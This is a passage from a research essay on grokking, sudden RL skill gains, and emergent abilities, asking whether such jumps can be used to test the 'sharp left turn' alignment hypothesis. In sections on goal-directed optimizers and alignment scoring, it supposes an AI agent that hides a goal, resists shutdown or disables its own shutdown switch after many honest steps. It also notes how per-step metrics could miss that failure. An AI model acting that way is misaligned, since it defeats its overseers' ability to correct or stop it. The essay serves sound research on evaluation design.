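These controls need recalibrating for each new network. A weight decay of 2.0 mostly prevented grokking in the table above, but in the 2024 experiments it shortened the delay and made the jump sharper. Pearce and colleagues saw a delay on their puzzle with thirty digits, while Truong, Truong and colleagues ran a very similar puzzle 15 times and saw none. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), whose "misalignment" is unrelated to AI alignment, attributes such differences to how much the sets of weights that give low error on the training examples overlap with those that give low error on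 the held-out ones. The network's design and the dataset determine this overlap, and where it is large, no adjustment of the other settings can produce grokking.

In a setup that does grok, though, adjusting this setting lets a researcher train two networks of the same design on the same data for the same number of steps and have only one of them suddenly generalize. Developers of large models rarely have such a clean way to separate the effects of a new ability from those of more training.

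### Grokking in language-model pretraining

Unlike the networks in these puzzles, a language model in pretraining is trained on most of its text only once and learns many things at the same time. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorized once the model's error on it became and stayed low. They then compared when the model memorized texts with when it improved on benchmarks for mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

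They found that the model reached low error on different groups of texts at different times, rather than grokking all at once. Improvement on related benchmark questions came later, with longer delays for harder material. The model improved at mathematics and coding only after it had memorized many more texts than it needed to improve on common-sense questions.

The delays are more convincing than the jumps in accuracy. Li and colleagues grouped benchmark questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to get them consistently right. A group chosen this way will show a rise in accuracy around that checkpoint even if the model's overall ability is improving steadily. There were also only ten checkpoints, so we can't tell how sudden a change between two of them was.

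Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, point out that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the results might not reflect pretraining alone. Muckatira and colleagues trained their own models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, and tested them without fine-tuning. Each test item was a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and the model passed if it gave the grammatical one a higher probability. They separated items whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text from those whose key phrase had not.

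For five grammatical patterns, the models reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases before they reached it on the unfamiliar ones. Random divisions of the same items rarely produced such large gaps, so exposure to the phrases seems to matter. A sixth pattern showed no gap. The researchers had discarded patterns that the models learned too early or too late for a transition to be measurable, so the study shows that delayed generalization can happen in pretraining, but not how common it is. The effect is also milder than grokking. The models had probably seen the same grammatical rules in other phrases, so it isn't surprising that they handled familiar wording first.

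The formation of induction heads is a better example of a sudden change in language models, though it involves no memorization plateau. An induction head is a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the same word will follow it again. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 transformers. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and the model became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. This ability is useful in almost any subject, so it is closer than modular addition to the broad gain that Soares has in mind.

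### When the training recipe creates the effect

Some apparent cases of grokking come from handicapping the network. A well-known example uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that even simple programs can classify well. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues re-examined it and found that the training setup multiplied the network's initial weights by more than four and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. The network improved late but reached only about 80% accuracy, while an older, simpler method can reach nearly 98%. Its internal representations of the digits got worse during the plateau, whereas in modular addition they improve. With ordinary initial weights and the full dataset, the delay disappeared.

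Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that this is the usual situation outside small algorithmic puzzles. They point out that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed, and that how striking a jump looks often depends on the choice of metric. They still recommend studying grokking as an extreme case for testing general theories of learning, since a theory that explains only grokking is of little practical use.

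An experiment on the sharp left turn can use an artificial recipe, because the jump doesn't need to arise naturally. The recipe becomes a problem if it damages the network in ways that could also damage an alignment property. In the MNIST case, if such a property deteriorated during the plateau, the inflated weights might be the cause.

### Could a goal-directed optimizer appear this way?

Some alignment researchers have suggested that grokking shows how a goal-directed optimizer could suddenly take control of a network. Suppose a system in training has memorized good moves for a huge number of situations. A component that detects regularities and plans ahead could produce the same moves more compactly, much as the trigonometric circuit replaces a table of sums. Weight decay would favor this planner, which would take over more and more situations while the system's behavior in training stayed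 the same. The planner could have any goal that led to the moves rewarded in training. In new situations, the system could then be far more capable than before while pursuing a goal its developers never wanted.

The modular addition experiments support part of this account. Training can replace a network's mechanism without changing its behavior on the training data, and the new mechanism can work where the old one failed. But in these experiments, training selected between a solution that was useless on new pairs and one that solved all of them. Training a modern AI agent is more likely to select among strategies that each generalize to some extent. The experiments also don't show that a planner would need smaller weights than the collection of habits it replaced, and the planner might be much larger.

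Quintin Pope, who rejected the evolution analogy, also doubts that grokking is relevant. He thinks a network groks when a poor training setup makes it memorize first, but some regularization (pressure toward simpler solutions, such as weight decay) eventually corrects the mistake. Developers of an advanced system would presumably train it well, so it would generalize from the start. Jeffares and van der Schaar cite his concern that results from such simple tasks may not carry over to realistic ones. Pearce and colleagues likewise call grokking "a contingent phenomenon", because they trained over a thousand models and found that it disappeared when settings such as weight decay or data size weren't right.

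The evidence on settings mostly supports Pope, but more on the delay than on the suddenness. Better training can remove the long wait in modular addition and still leave a sharp improvement. Induction heads form abruptly in ordinary language models, and Pope accepts them as a more realistic example of a phase transition. It is still disputed whether a planner with its own goal would form in the same way as a circuit that copies text or adds numbers. The grokking experiments described here provide no evidence on that question, because none of the networks pursues a goal.

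### What would have to be added

The gain in modular addition is sudden but limited to unseen examples of the same task. A network that has grokked addition modulo 113 is no better at multiplication or at other kinds of task. Grokking therefore matches only a very reduced form of the sharp left turn's first claim, that capabilities generalize to many domains. To test for broader generalization, researchers would need to train a network on several related tasks and check whether a jump in one improves performance on the others.

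Reproducing the sharp left turn would also require a task that a network can generalize from in more than one way. In modular addition, the network finds exactly the rule its trainers wanted. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, built a task in which this is not guaranteed. A small transformer sees five whole numbers and has to tell whether their sum is odd or even. In most of the training examples, checking whether the largest number is odd or even also gives the right answer. The researchers then test the transformer on examples where this shortcut always gives the wrong answer.

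When the shortcut worked in 90% of training examples, 23 of 30 two-layer networks at some point learned the true rule well enough to answer every test example correctly. None did when the shortcut worked only half the time, no better than chance. The researchers think this difference arises because the network quickly masters the examples that fit the shortcut, and the exceptions then dominate its training. One-layer networks tended to stay with the shortcut. With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 two-layer networks found the true rule. Fifteen of those later fell back to nearly shortcut-level performance, so a single test at the right moment would have made them look reliable.

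This puzzle adds a wrong way to generalize, but learning the true rule is still a capability. An alignment property would have to be a separate behavior that the network already showed reliably. For instance, researchers could train the network to withhold its answer whenever a marker appeared in the input, and confirm before the jump that it did so on marked pairs it had never seen. If it started answering marked pairs after the jump, they could investigate whether the new circuit was overriding the restriction.

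Varying weight decay alone could not settle that question, because weight decay might erase the restriction directly as well as affect whether the network groks. Researchers would have to produce the jump in several ways, for instance by changing the amount of data in some runs and the initial weights in others, and check whether the restriction failed each time the new circuit took over. They would also need runs with the same settings in which the network learned nothing new. Even a clear result would only concern interference between two circuits. The withheld answers would not help the network achieve anything, so it would have none of the reasons to evade a restriction that Soares and Yudkowsky expect a capable system to have.

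## Sudden skill gains in language models trained by reinforcement learning

A sudden skill gain would be more useful for testing the sharp left turn in a language model that already follows instructions and refuses some harmful requests, because that model has alignment properties to lose, unlike the networks in the grokking experiments. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to produce a sudden gain in such a model.

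Sun and colleagues wanted to settle a different dispute, about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do. Skeptics had found that a model without this training, given enough attempts at each problem, solves at least as many problems as the trained version. Sun and colleagues therefore needed problems that a model could not solve at all before training.

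### A puzzle outside the model's experience

Their benchmark, DELTA, generates programming problems from templates and groups them into families whose problems share a solution method. Fourteen of the families come from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. Sun and colleagues replaced the game's pictures with a small new programming language that could not have been in any model's pretraining data. A program can remove a color from the front of the tape and route the robot based on that color, or add a color to the end. In a blog post, they compare this to a Turing machine that reads only on the left and writes only on the right.

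The main experiment used a family of problems called HAS, in which the program must accept a robot if its tape contains a given sequence, such as blue-red-red-red, and reject it otherwise. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each. One of its failed programs stops checking at the first wrong color, so it rejects any tape that begins with red, even if the right sequence comes later.

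After training, the model wrote a small but complete algorithm for the same problem. When the program reads a wrong color, it returns to the appropriate earlier stage and keeps reading. If the sequence never appears, the program sends the robot around a loop forever, which the rules count as a rejection.

### Why pass/fail rewards alone did not work

Sun and colleagues trained the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a group of 16 programs for each problem. A program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. GRPO then compares each program with the rest of its group, using a formula that Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, set out:

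advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one program in 16 passes, its advantage is about 3.9, and each failed program's is about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so the group provides no information about how to change the model. Pass/fail training on HAS made no progress because no program passed.

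Sun and colleagues gave partial credit, rewarding each program for the fraction of tests it passed, so that two failed programs could earn different rewards. The model improved for about 100 steps and then leveled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. They do not establish why it stopped improving, but a likely reason is that an incorrect program can earn much of the credit. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes every test in which the tape lacks the sequence.

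The solution was to train with partial credit first, then switch to pass/fail rewards. For about 450 steps after the switch, under 1% of the model's programs passed every test. Then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Each step used 48 problems and 768 programs, so even a success rate of half a percent would have given GRPO about four correct programs per step to reinforce. Each success makes further successes more likely, which gives the model more groups to learn from. This helps explain why the rise was fast once it started.

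Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but the language model, unlike the small networks, was also failing on its training problems during the plateau. It was therefore slow to find a solution, rather than slow to generalize from one it had already found.

### What moves the jump, and what prevents it

Experience replay, which puts earlier successful programs back into later groups, made the jump happen sooner but slowed the climb that followed. Showing the model which tests it had failed and letting it continue also made the jump happen sooner, but training became less stable. The model often kept its original wrong answer even after seeing the failed tests.

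Sun and colleagues also replaced the warm-up with easier puzzles, training the model on three basic families and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. Of these two, REGEX requires programs that recognize patterns of colors, while COMPR requires programs that read the colors as binary digits and check whether the number is large enough. The model went on to master HAS after training on REGEX, but its success rate stayed low after COMPR. Recognizing patterns is much closer to what HAS requires, so the kind of preparation mattered as well as its difficulty.

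The whole approach failed on PREPEND, a harder family of problems that asks for colors at the front of the tape. Partial credit rose a little and leveled off, and no program ever passed every test. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) saw a similar failure on a graph path-finding task that a model never solved on its own. Rewarding intermediate progress did not help there, but mixing in easier versions of the task did, as long as they were not all very easy. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), the paper version of their study, describes the hard case as a star-shaped graph with ten branches, each ten steps long.

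A model that occasionally solves a problem will not necessarily suddenly get much better at it. Chen and colleagues trained three small models on mathematics and followed the problems that each model at first solved less than 10% of the time. The models never improved much on roughly half of those they solved at least once during training. Supplying more correct solutions did not fix this. The parameter changes that would have helped with these problems had little in common with those that helped with other problems, so progress did not carry over. When training continued for longer, the reward on some of the difficult problems rose sharply, but performance on separate validation problems fell at the same time, so a sudden rise on training problems is not always a gain in capability.

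### How far the skill transferred

To measure transfer, Sun and colleagues used another part of DELTA, in which the model writes a Python program that predicts the position of an object bouncing inside a polygon at a given time. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 6,000 basic problems from six families, which covered complications such as gravity, a rotating container or several objects. The model could already solve a few of these problems, so it needed no warm-up. The model's success rate stayed near zero until about step 200 and then jumped to about 70%. They then tested the model on problems that differed from the training set in several ways.

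| Test problems | What is different from training | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing except the particular scenes | 70–85% |
| Easy | Smaller containers with more sides, and faster objects | 50–75% |
| Medium | The same changes, taken further | 15–50% |
| Hard | The same changes, taken further still | Below 10% |
| Recombined | Two complications at once, such as a container that both rotates and moves | 60–70% |
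| Periodic | Special starting conditions that make the object repeat its path exactly | Near zero |

The model's improvement on the recombined problems is the most impressive result, because it solved almost none of them before training and never practiced the combinations. Sun and colleagues suggest that code makes this easy, since a programmer can often merge two pieces of a simulation without a new idea. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports a similar pattern in Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The trained models could handle more numbers and new arrangements of the calculation, but remained weak at arrangements with most of the operations nested on the right-hand side.

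Sun and colleagues think the periodic problems require the model to discover a new principle. But the objects in these scenes still bounce according to the same rules, so a fully correct simulator should handle them. The near-zero score suggests that the model's programs worked reliably only on the kinds of scene it had trained on. In either case, the skill gained in the jump had clear limits, even within bouncing-object problems. These results come from the simulation task alone, so they do not show how far the HAS skill would generalize.

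### How repeatable the jump is

Sun and colleagues saw the same plateau and rise when they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on REGEX and Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family, on HAS. Counting the simulation run, the jump appeared on three kinds of task and in two models. On REGEX, performance collapsed when training continued after the model had mastered the puzzles.

The evidence is weaker than this list suggests. Their published settings list a single random seed, and they do not report how much the timing varies between runs. Ootani (2026) points out in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* that studies of grokking commonly have this weakness. The curves for the additional runs also show success only on training problems, a measure that Chen and colleagues' validation results give some reason to distrust.

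Many reinforcement learning runs show no sudden jump in skill. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) fits a smooth three-phase curve to the training rewards of three models, and the curve accounts for at least 91% of the variation in each. An experimenter who wants a jump has to choose the task and training recipe with some care.

### A theory of the plateau

In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical account of when to expect a sudden gain. They study a very small transformer on an idealized task. Each problem gives a starting state and a list of L operations to carry out in order, like instructions for shuffling a deck of cards. The model receives a reward of 1 if its final state is correct and 0 otherwise. It can already carry out any single operation, but has to learn which operation on the list to apply at each step.

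The assumption that the model has the individual skills is important. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning builds new composite skills only when the model already has the individual skills.

Let Δ measure how reliably the model takes the correct step, with 1 meaning always. Apart from lucky guesses, the chance of finishing a problem correctly is about Δ^L. If Δ is 0.9, the model succeeds on 59% of five-step problems but on only 2.5% of 35-step ones. If Δ rises to 0.99, the figures are 95% and 70%. (In the full theory Δ is also somewhat lower for longer problems, because the model has more items to choose from.) The strength of the learning signal is proportional to

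Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

The learning signal is tiny both when the model almost never succeeds and when it has almost nothing left to correct. A model that starts without the skill therefore learns almost nothing from long problems alone. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this difficulty in the theory because it corrects every step separately.

Suppose training mixes problems of several lengths, each R times as long as the one before. The model learns the shortest problems first, which makes it more reliable at the individual steps that longer problems also need. If R is only two or three, the model begins to succeed at the next length while it is still learning from the shorter problems, which Huang and colleagues call a relay. If R is much larger, the model must become almost perfect at the short problems before it has any real chance at the long ones. By then the short problems provide very little signal,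 so the last improvements come extremely slowly. The model makes no visible progress on the long problems until they come within reach, and then they provide a strong signal.

Theorem 5.1 makes the case of wide gaps precise. For the k-th length, let V(k) be the first training step at which the expected reward reaches 1%, and M(k) the first at which it reaches 99%. For every transition from one length to the next, except the last, the theorem gives

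V(k+1) − M(k) = Θ̃(L_max/η) × d^(C − 1)

M(k+1) − V(k+1) ≤ Õ(L_max/η) × L_(k+1)

The first line gives the length of the plateau, and the second gives an upper limit on how long the rise lasts. L_max is the longest problem length, η is the size of each training step, and d is the number of possible states. C is a constant that depends on the model's existing single-step skill and equals the length of the shortest problems in the mixture. The symbols Θ̃ and Õ mean "in proportion to" and "at most in proportion to", ignoring logarithmic factors. Since no problem is longer than d, and C is large, the plateau lasts far longer than the rise when there are many states.

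Theorem 5.2 covers narrow gaps, where R is at least 2 but does not grow with the number of states. The limit on the rise stays the same, but the plateau is now at most

Õ(L_max/η) × d^(RC/(C + R) − 1)

If C were 10, for instance, the exponent of d would be 9 with wide gaps and about 0.7 with R = 2. Changing the spacing therefore greatly changes the wait before each rise but doesn't change the limit on the rise itself. With narrow gaps, the rises follow each other closely and overall progress looks gradual, while wide gaps separate them with long periods of no apparent progress.

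### Testing the dial

Huang and colleagues trained a small network on lists of 5, 15 and 45 operations, and again on lists of only 5 and 35. In the closely spaced mixture, progress on each length carried over to the next. In the other, success on the 35-step problems stayed near zero throughout training.

They also trained two Qwen models to multiply whole numbers, using longer numbers for harder problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model quickly learned 3-digit or 4-digit multiplication when trained on either length alone, but it still scored zero after 1,000 steps on 5-digit problems alone. They then compared training it on a mixture of every length from 3 to 9 digits with training it on a mixture of 3, 6 and 9 digits. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they compared a mixture of 4, 6 and 10 digits with one of 4, 10 and 18. When the gaps between lengths were narrow, the models improved on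 each length soon after the previous one. When the gaps were wide, they plateaued for a long time on the middle length and stayed at zero on the longest throughout.

These experiments support the predicted plateau better than the predicted rise. A model that still scores zero when training stops might have been about to improve, or might never have improved. The larger model's two mixtures also differ in more than spacing, because only one includes 18-digit problems. The comparison for the smaller model is fairer, since both mixtures end at nine digits.

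The theory varies only the length of a problem. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems in practice may also need rarer skills or involve unfamiliar subjects. The theory also does not directly explain the jump on HAS, which Sun and colleagues produced without a planned series of problem lengths. Huang and colleagues nevertheless cite that jump as an example of the same pattern.

Two models trained on curricula with different spacing could end up with different solutions to the same task, as well as learning it at different speeds. Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, analyzed a simple task in which an agent has to intercept a target. A curriculum made little difference when rewards were frequent, but when they were rare, the agent sometimes could not learn without one. The useful curricula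 also helped the agent avoid poor strategies that it might otherwise have settled on.

### What the jumps offer an alignment experiment

Sun and colleagues' recipe produces a sudden skill gain in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model whose alignment can also be tested. Researchers could measure how often it refuses harmful requests, or how it responds to a shutdown instruction, at checkpoints before, during and after the gain. A run of 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so a well-funded laboratory could afford to repeat it with different seeds. Comparing REGEX and COMPR is also useful, because it gives two models with similar amounts of preparation, only one of which masters HAS.

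Neither Sun and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues measured any alignment property, so we don't know whether one would persist through the gains they report. The gains are also much narrower than the sharp left turn requires. A model that goes from 0% to 100% on tape puzzles is not known to have improved at law or biology, and skill at sorting robots gives it no new reason to avoid shutdown. Soares and Yudkowsky would therefore have little reason to change their minds if its alignment properties held.

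If an alignment property failed, the cause would be hard to identify. Sun and colleagues trained without the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, so nothing in the training held its other behavior in place. The collapse on REGEX shows that training can also damage a model after the jump. The plateau is not a fair comparison for the rise, even over the same number of steps, because the amount of training signal differs. Under pass/fail rewards, the model learns only from groups that contain both a success and a failure. At most about 15% of groups do when the success rate is below 1%, but almost all do when it is near 50%. The model therefore receives most of its training signal while its skill is growing fastest, and an alignment property that failed then might have failed because of either the training signal or the skill gain.

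## Whether a jump is real or made by the measurement

Sun and colleagues counted a tape-sorting program as a success only if it passed every test. Such a score can stay near zero while a model improves steadily, then rise sharply as the last errors disappear, so a jump in the score doesn't by itself show that the model changed abruptly. Researchers have argued about this since 2022, mostly by comparing language models of different sizes.

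### Abilities that only larger models have

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and gives dozens of examples. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, but models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

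Such abilities are hard to forecast. Even at 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 could not tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected a flaw in the design and suggested a different one. Google's PaLM later did better than chance on this task at 540 billion parameters without that change. If dangerous abilities appear in the same way, tests on today's models give little warning of what the next ones will be able to do.

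Wei and colleagues compared finished models, each trained separately, so their curves do not show how suddenly any one model improved. They also caution that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed. For example, fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got the same benefit from smaller models with a different design.

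### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the abruptness usually comes from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is correct. If the model gets each token right with the same probability, and errors are independent, then

chance of a fully correct answer = (accuracy per token)^10

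| Accuracy per token | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

Accuracy per token rises by 15 percentage points from each row to the next. The first increase adds about one point to the score, and the last adds almost fifty. Small tests exaggerate the effect. On a test with 100 questions, the model in the first row would score zero about nine times out of ten, and so seem to lack the ability altogether.

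Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, because they usually count only the option the model gives the highest probability. On a question with two options, a model that raises its probability for the correct one from 49% to 51% goes from being marked wrong to being marked right. If many questions cross this boundary at about the same model size, the total score rises abruptly.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having GPT-3 models of several sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match scores jumped as model size increased, but the improvement was smooth when they scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to make each one correct. They also used larger test sets and found that even the smallest models beat chance on exact match.

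They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks from which Wei and colleagues had drawn several examples. More than 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified there appeared under one of two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. LaMDA's sudden gains on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers scored it by the probability it gave to the right answer. They also created jumps on purpose, choosing metrics that made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities abruptly. They had not seen anyone report such jumps in these networks before.

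Both sides agree that exact matching can disguise gradual improvement. Wei and colleagues had warned of this before the "mirage" reply. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability of the right answer rose in small models whose scores stayed near chance. They did not think this explained everything, partly because it gave no way to predict the model size at which the score would rise. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists also thought the reply did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

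The practical change can be sudden even when the underlying measure is smooth. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and an attack on a computer system may fail if any one of its steps fails. Someone who depends on complete answers would notice a large difference between 11% and 60%. The criticism by Schaeffer and colleagues is therefore strongest against the inference that something new must have appeared inside the model, and much weaker against the claim that the model can suddenly do new things.

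### Jumps that survive a smoother measure

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, instead of their size. Models with the same loss performed equally well on various tasks even if they differed in size and amount of training data, as long as they had the same data source, tokenization and architecture. On some tasks, performance began to improve only when the loss fell below a particular value, even when measured with continuous metrics.

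This makes the question easier to study in a laboratory, because a single model's loss falls as it trains. As Kendiukhov notes, emergent abilities are phase transitions during training on this view. A researcher could look for them in the checkpoints of one run, without training a whole family of models. But knowing that one ability has a threshold doesn't tell the researcher where the threshold for the next one is.

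Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, think both sides of this debate have overlooked chance. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each model size they trained 200 copies that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the copies split into a group that added the 40-digit numbers well and a group that did badly.

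Making the models larger gradually increased the share of copies in the successful group. Most studies train only one model at each size, so they would see a sudden jump if one model landed in the unsuccessful group and the next larger one landed in the successful group. With other seeds, the same procedure would give a smooth curve. The average over all 200 copies also rose fairly smoothly, while the most common result jumped.

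The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous score, the model's loss on whichever token of the answer it predicted worst, so exact matching had not created the split. They also found a really abrupt change at three layers, where successful copies first appeared and at once formed a separate group. Most copies began to succeed only at a larger size, so a researcher with one model per size would put the threshold too high.

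They found a similar split in a real language model. They erased part of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and retrained it 80 times on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the data, nearly every copy scored close to zero. At 10%, some copies still did, while others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, every copy scored roughly 25% or higher. Much of this jump came from learning to give an answer in the required format, which is much easier than learning MMLU's 57 subjects. A sudden rise on a benchmark can therefore reflect a skill that the benchmark was not designed to measure.

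Their third experiment is the most relevant to alignment. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, which is correct English. The other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give the same result for "My unicorn does move", but for "The dog that can swim will bark" the second produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Models with three layers followed the correct rule about 70% of the time. With six layers, most copies always followed it, but some always followed the wrong one, and chance determined which rule a copy applied.

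An alignment experiment with one run could mislead for the same reason. If copies of a model accept shutdown in 60% of responses on average, each copy might accept it 60% of the time, or six copies in ten might always accept it and the rest never. Telling these cases apart takes many runs. That is practical for tiny networks, but repeating Sun and colleagues' three-day training run 80 times would occupy the same 16 chips for about eight months.

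### Where the debate stands in 2026

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which dates from October, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps while others persist, including the splits between random seeds. The evidence seems to support this view that many published jumps are largely products of scoring but a few are real. We don't know how common real jumps are in the largest models, because nobody trains such a model 80 times.

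Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, objects that arguing about metrics misses the point. He considers these abilities emergent in the sense used in physics and biology, because they belong to the network as a whole and nobody can derive them from the behavior of individual neurons. He may be right, but a property of the whole network could still develop gradually, so his argument does not help predict how suddenly an ability will appear.

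Newer measures still have this problem. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's skill by its time horizon, which is how long people need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. A small improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, to five hours, requires a much larger improvement.

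When small networks grok modular addition, test loss falls sharply as accuracy jumps, so the jump is not just an effect of scoring with a threshold. Progress measures still show the underlying circuit forming gradually. In Sun and colleagues' language model experiment, the all-or-nothing score was also the reward, so the threshold affected what the model learned. Changing the metric afterward could reveal improvement during the plateau, but it could not remove the threshold's effect on training.

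### The same arithmetic in alignment scores

Evaluators often judge an AI agent by whether it completes a whole task without breaking a rule. If it breaks one on a fixed share of its steps, and the steps are independent, then

chance of a clean task = (1 − share of steps with a violation)^(number of steps)

An agent that breaks a rule on 0.1% of steps finishes 50 steps cleanly 95% of the time. At 2%, that falls to 36%. But its score can fall just as far even if its behavior at each step doesn't change.

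| Steps with a violation | Steps in the task | Tasks completed cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 61% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 37% |
| 2% | 50 | 36% |

The last two rows have almost the same score. In the last row, the agent has become twenty times as likely to break a rule at each step. In the row above it, the agent's disposition is unchanged, but its tasks are twenty times as long. More capable agents usually take on longer tasks, so a capability gain could seem to damage alignment when it has only given the agent more opportunities to go wrong. A lower score is therefore poor evidence of a sharp left turn, though it is still a serious concern for a company deciding whether to release the agent, because users will see more violations.

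Violations may also cluster. Suppose an agent breaks a rule on 2% of its steps because it misbehaves throughout one task in fifty and follows the rules in the rest. It completes 98% of its tasks cleanly, compared with 36% in the table. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false even for the tokens in an answer, and it is even less plausible for the steps of an agent pursuing a plan. The formula therefore shows how much task length alone could change a score, but researchers would need the agent's step-by-step record to find out how much it did.

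Counting violations per step can mislead in the opposite direction. An agent that works honestly for 999 steps and then disables its own shutdown switch has a violation rate of 0.1%. The failure that Soares and Yudkowsky predict could look like this, because the agent would have little reason to misbehave until it had an opportunity that mattered. It would be better to give the earlier and later models the same opportunities to misbehave, in tasks of the same length, and record how often each model takes them.

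Scoring can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose researchers ask a model whether it will accept shutdown, allow only "yes" or "no", and always record the more probable answer. If the probability of "yes" fell from 51% to 49%, the model would appear to go from complete acceptance to complete refusal. Recording the probability itself would show a drop of two percentage points. There is a similar disagreement about whether measurement produces the reported phase transitions in emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow training on a narrow kind of bad behavior.

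### The 2026 change in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI released data on a continuous measure that had also changed pace. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. He wants companies to use it in shared safety standards.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The measure is the average, over every token in the test text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to that token. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76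 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the correct next token, and a score of 0.76 to about 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss results for models released since 2022. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

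Thresholds in scoring cannot explain this, since the loss is the kind of continuous measure that Schaeffer and colleagues recommend, but other measurement problems might. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact. The test text was small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens. If the newer tokens are harder to predict, progress before 2026 would look slower than it was, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape.

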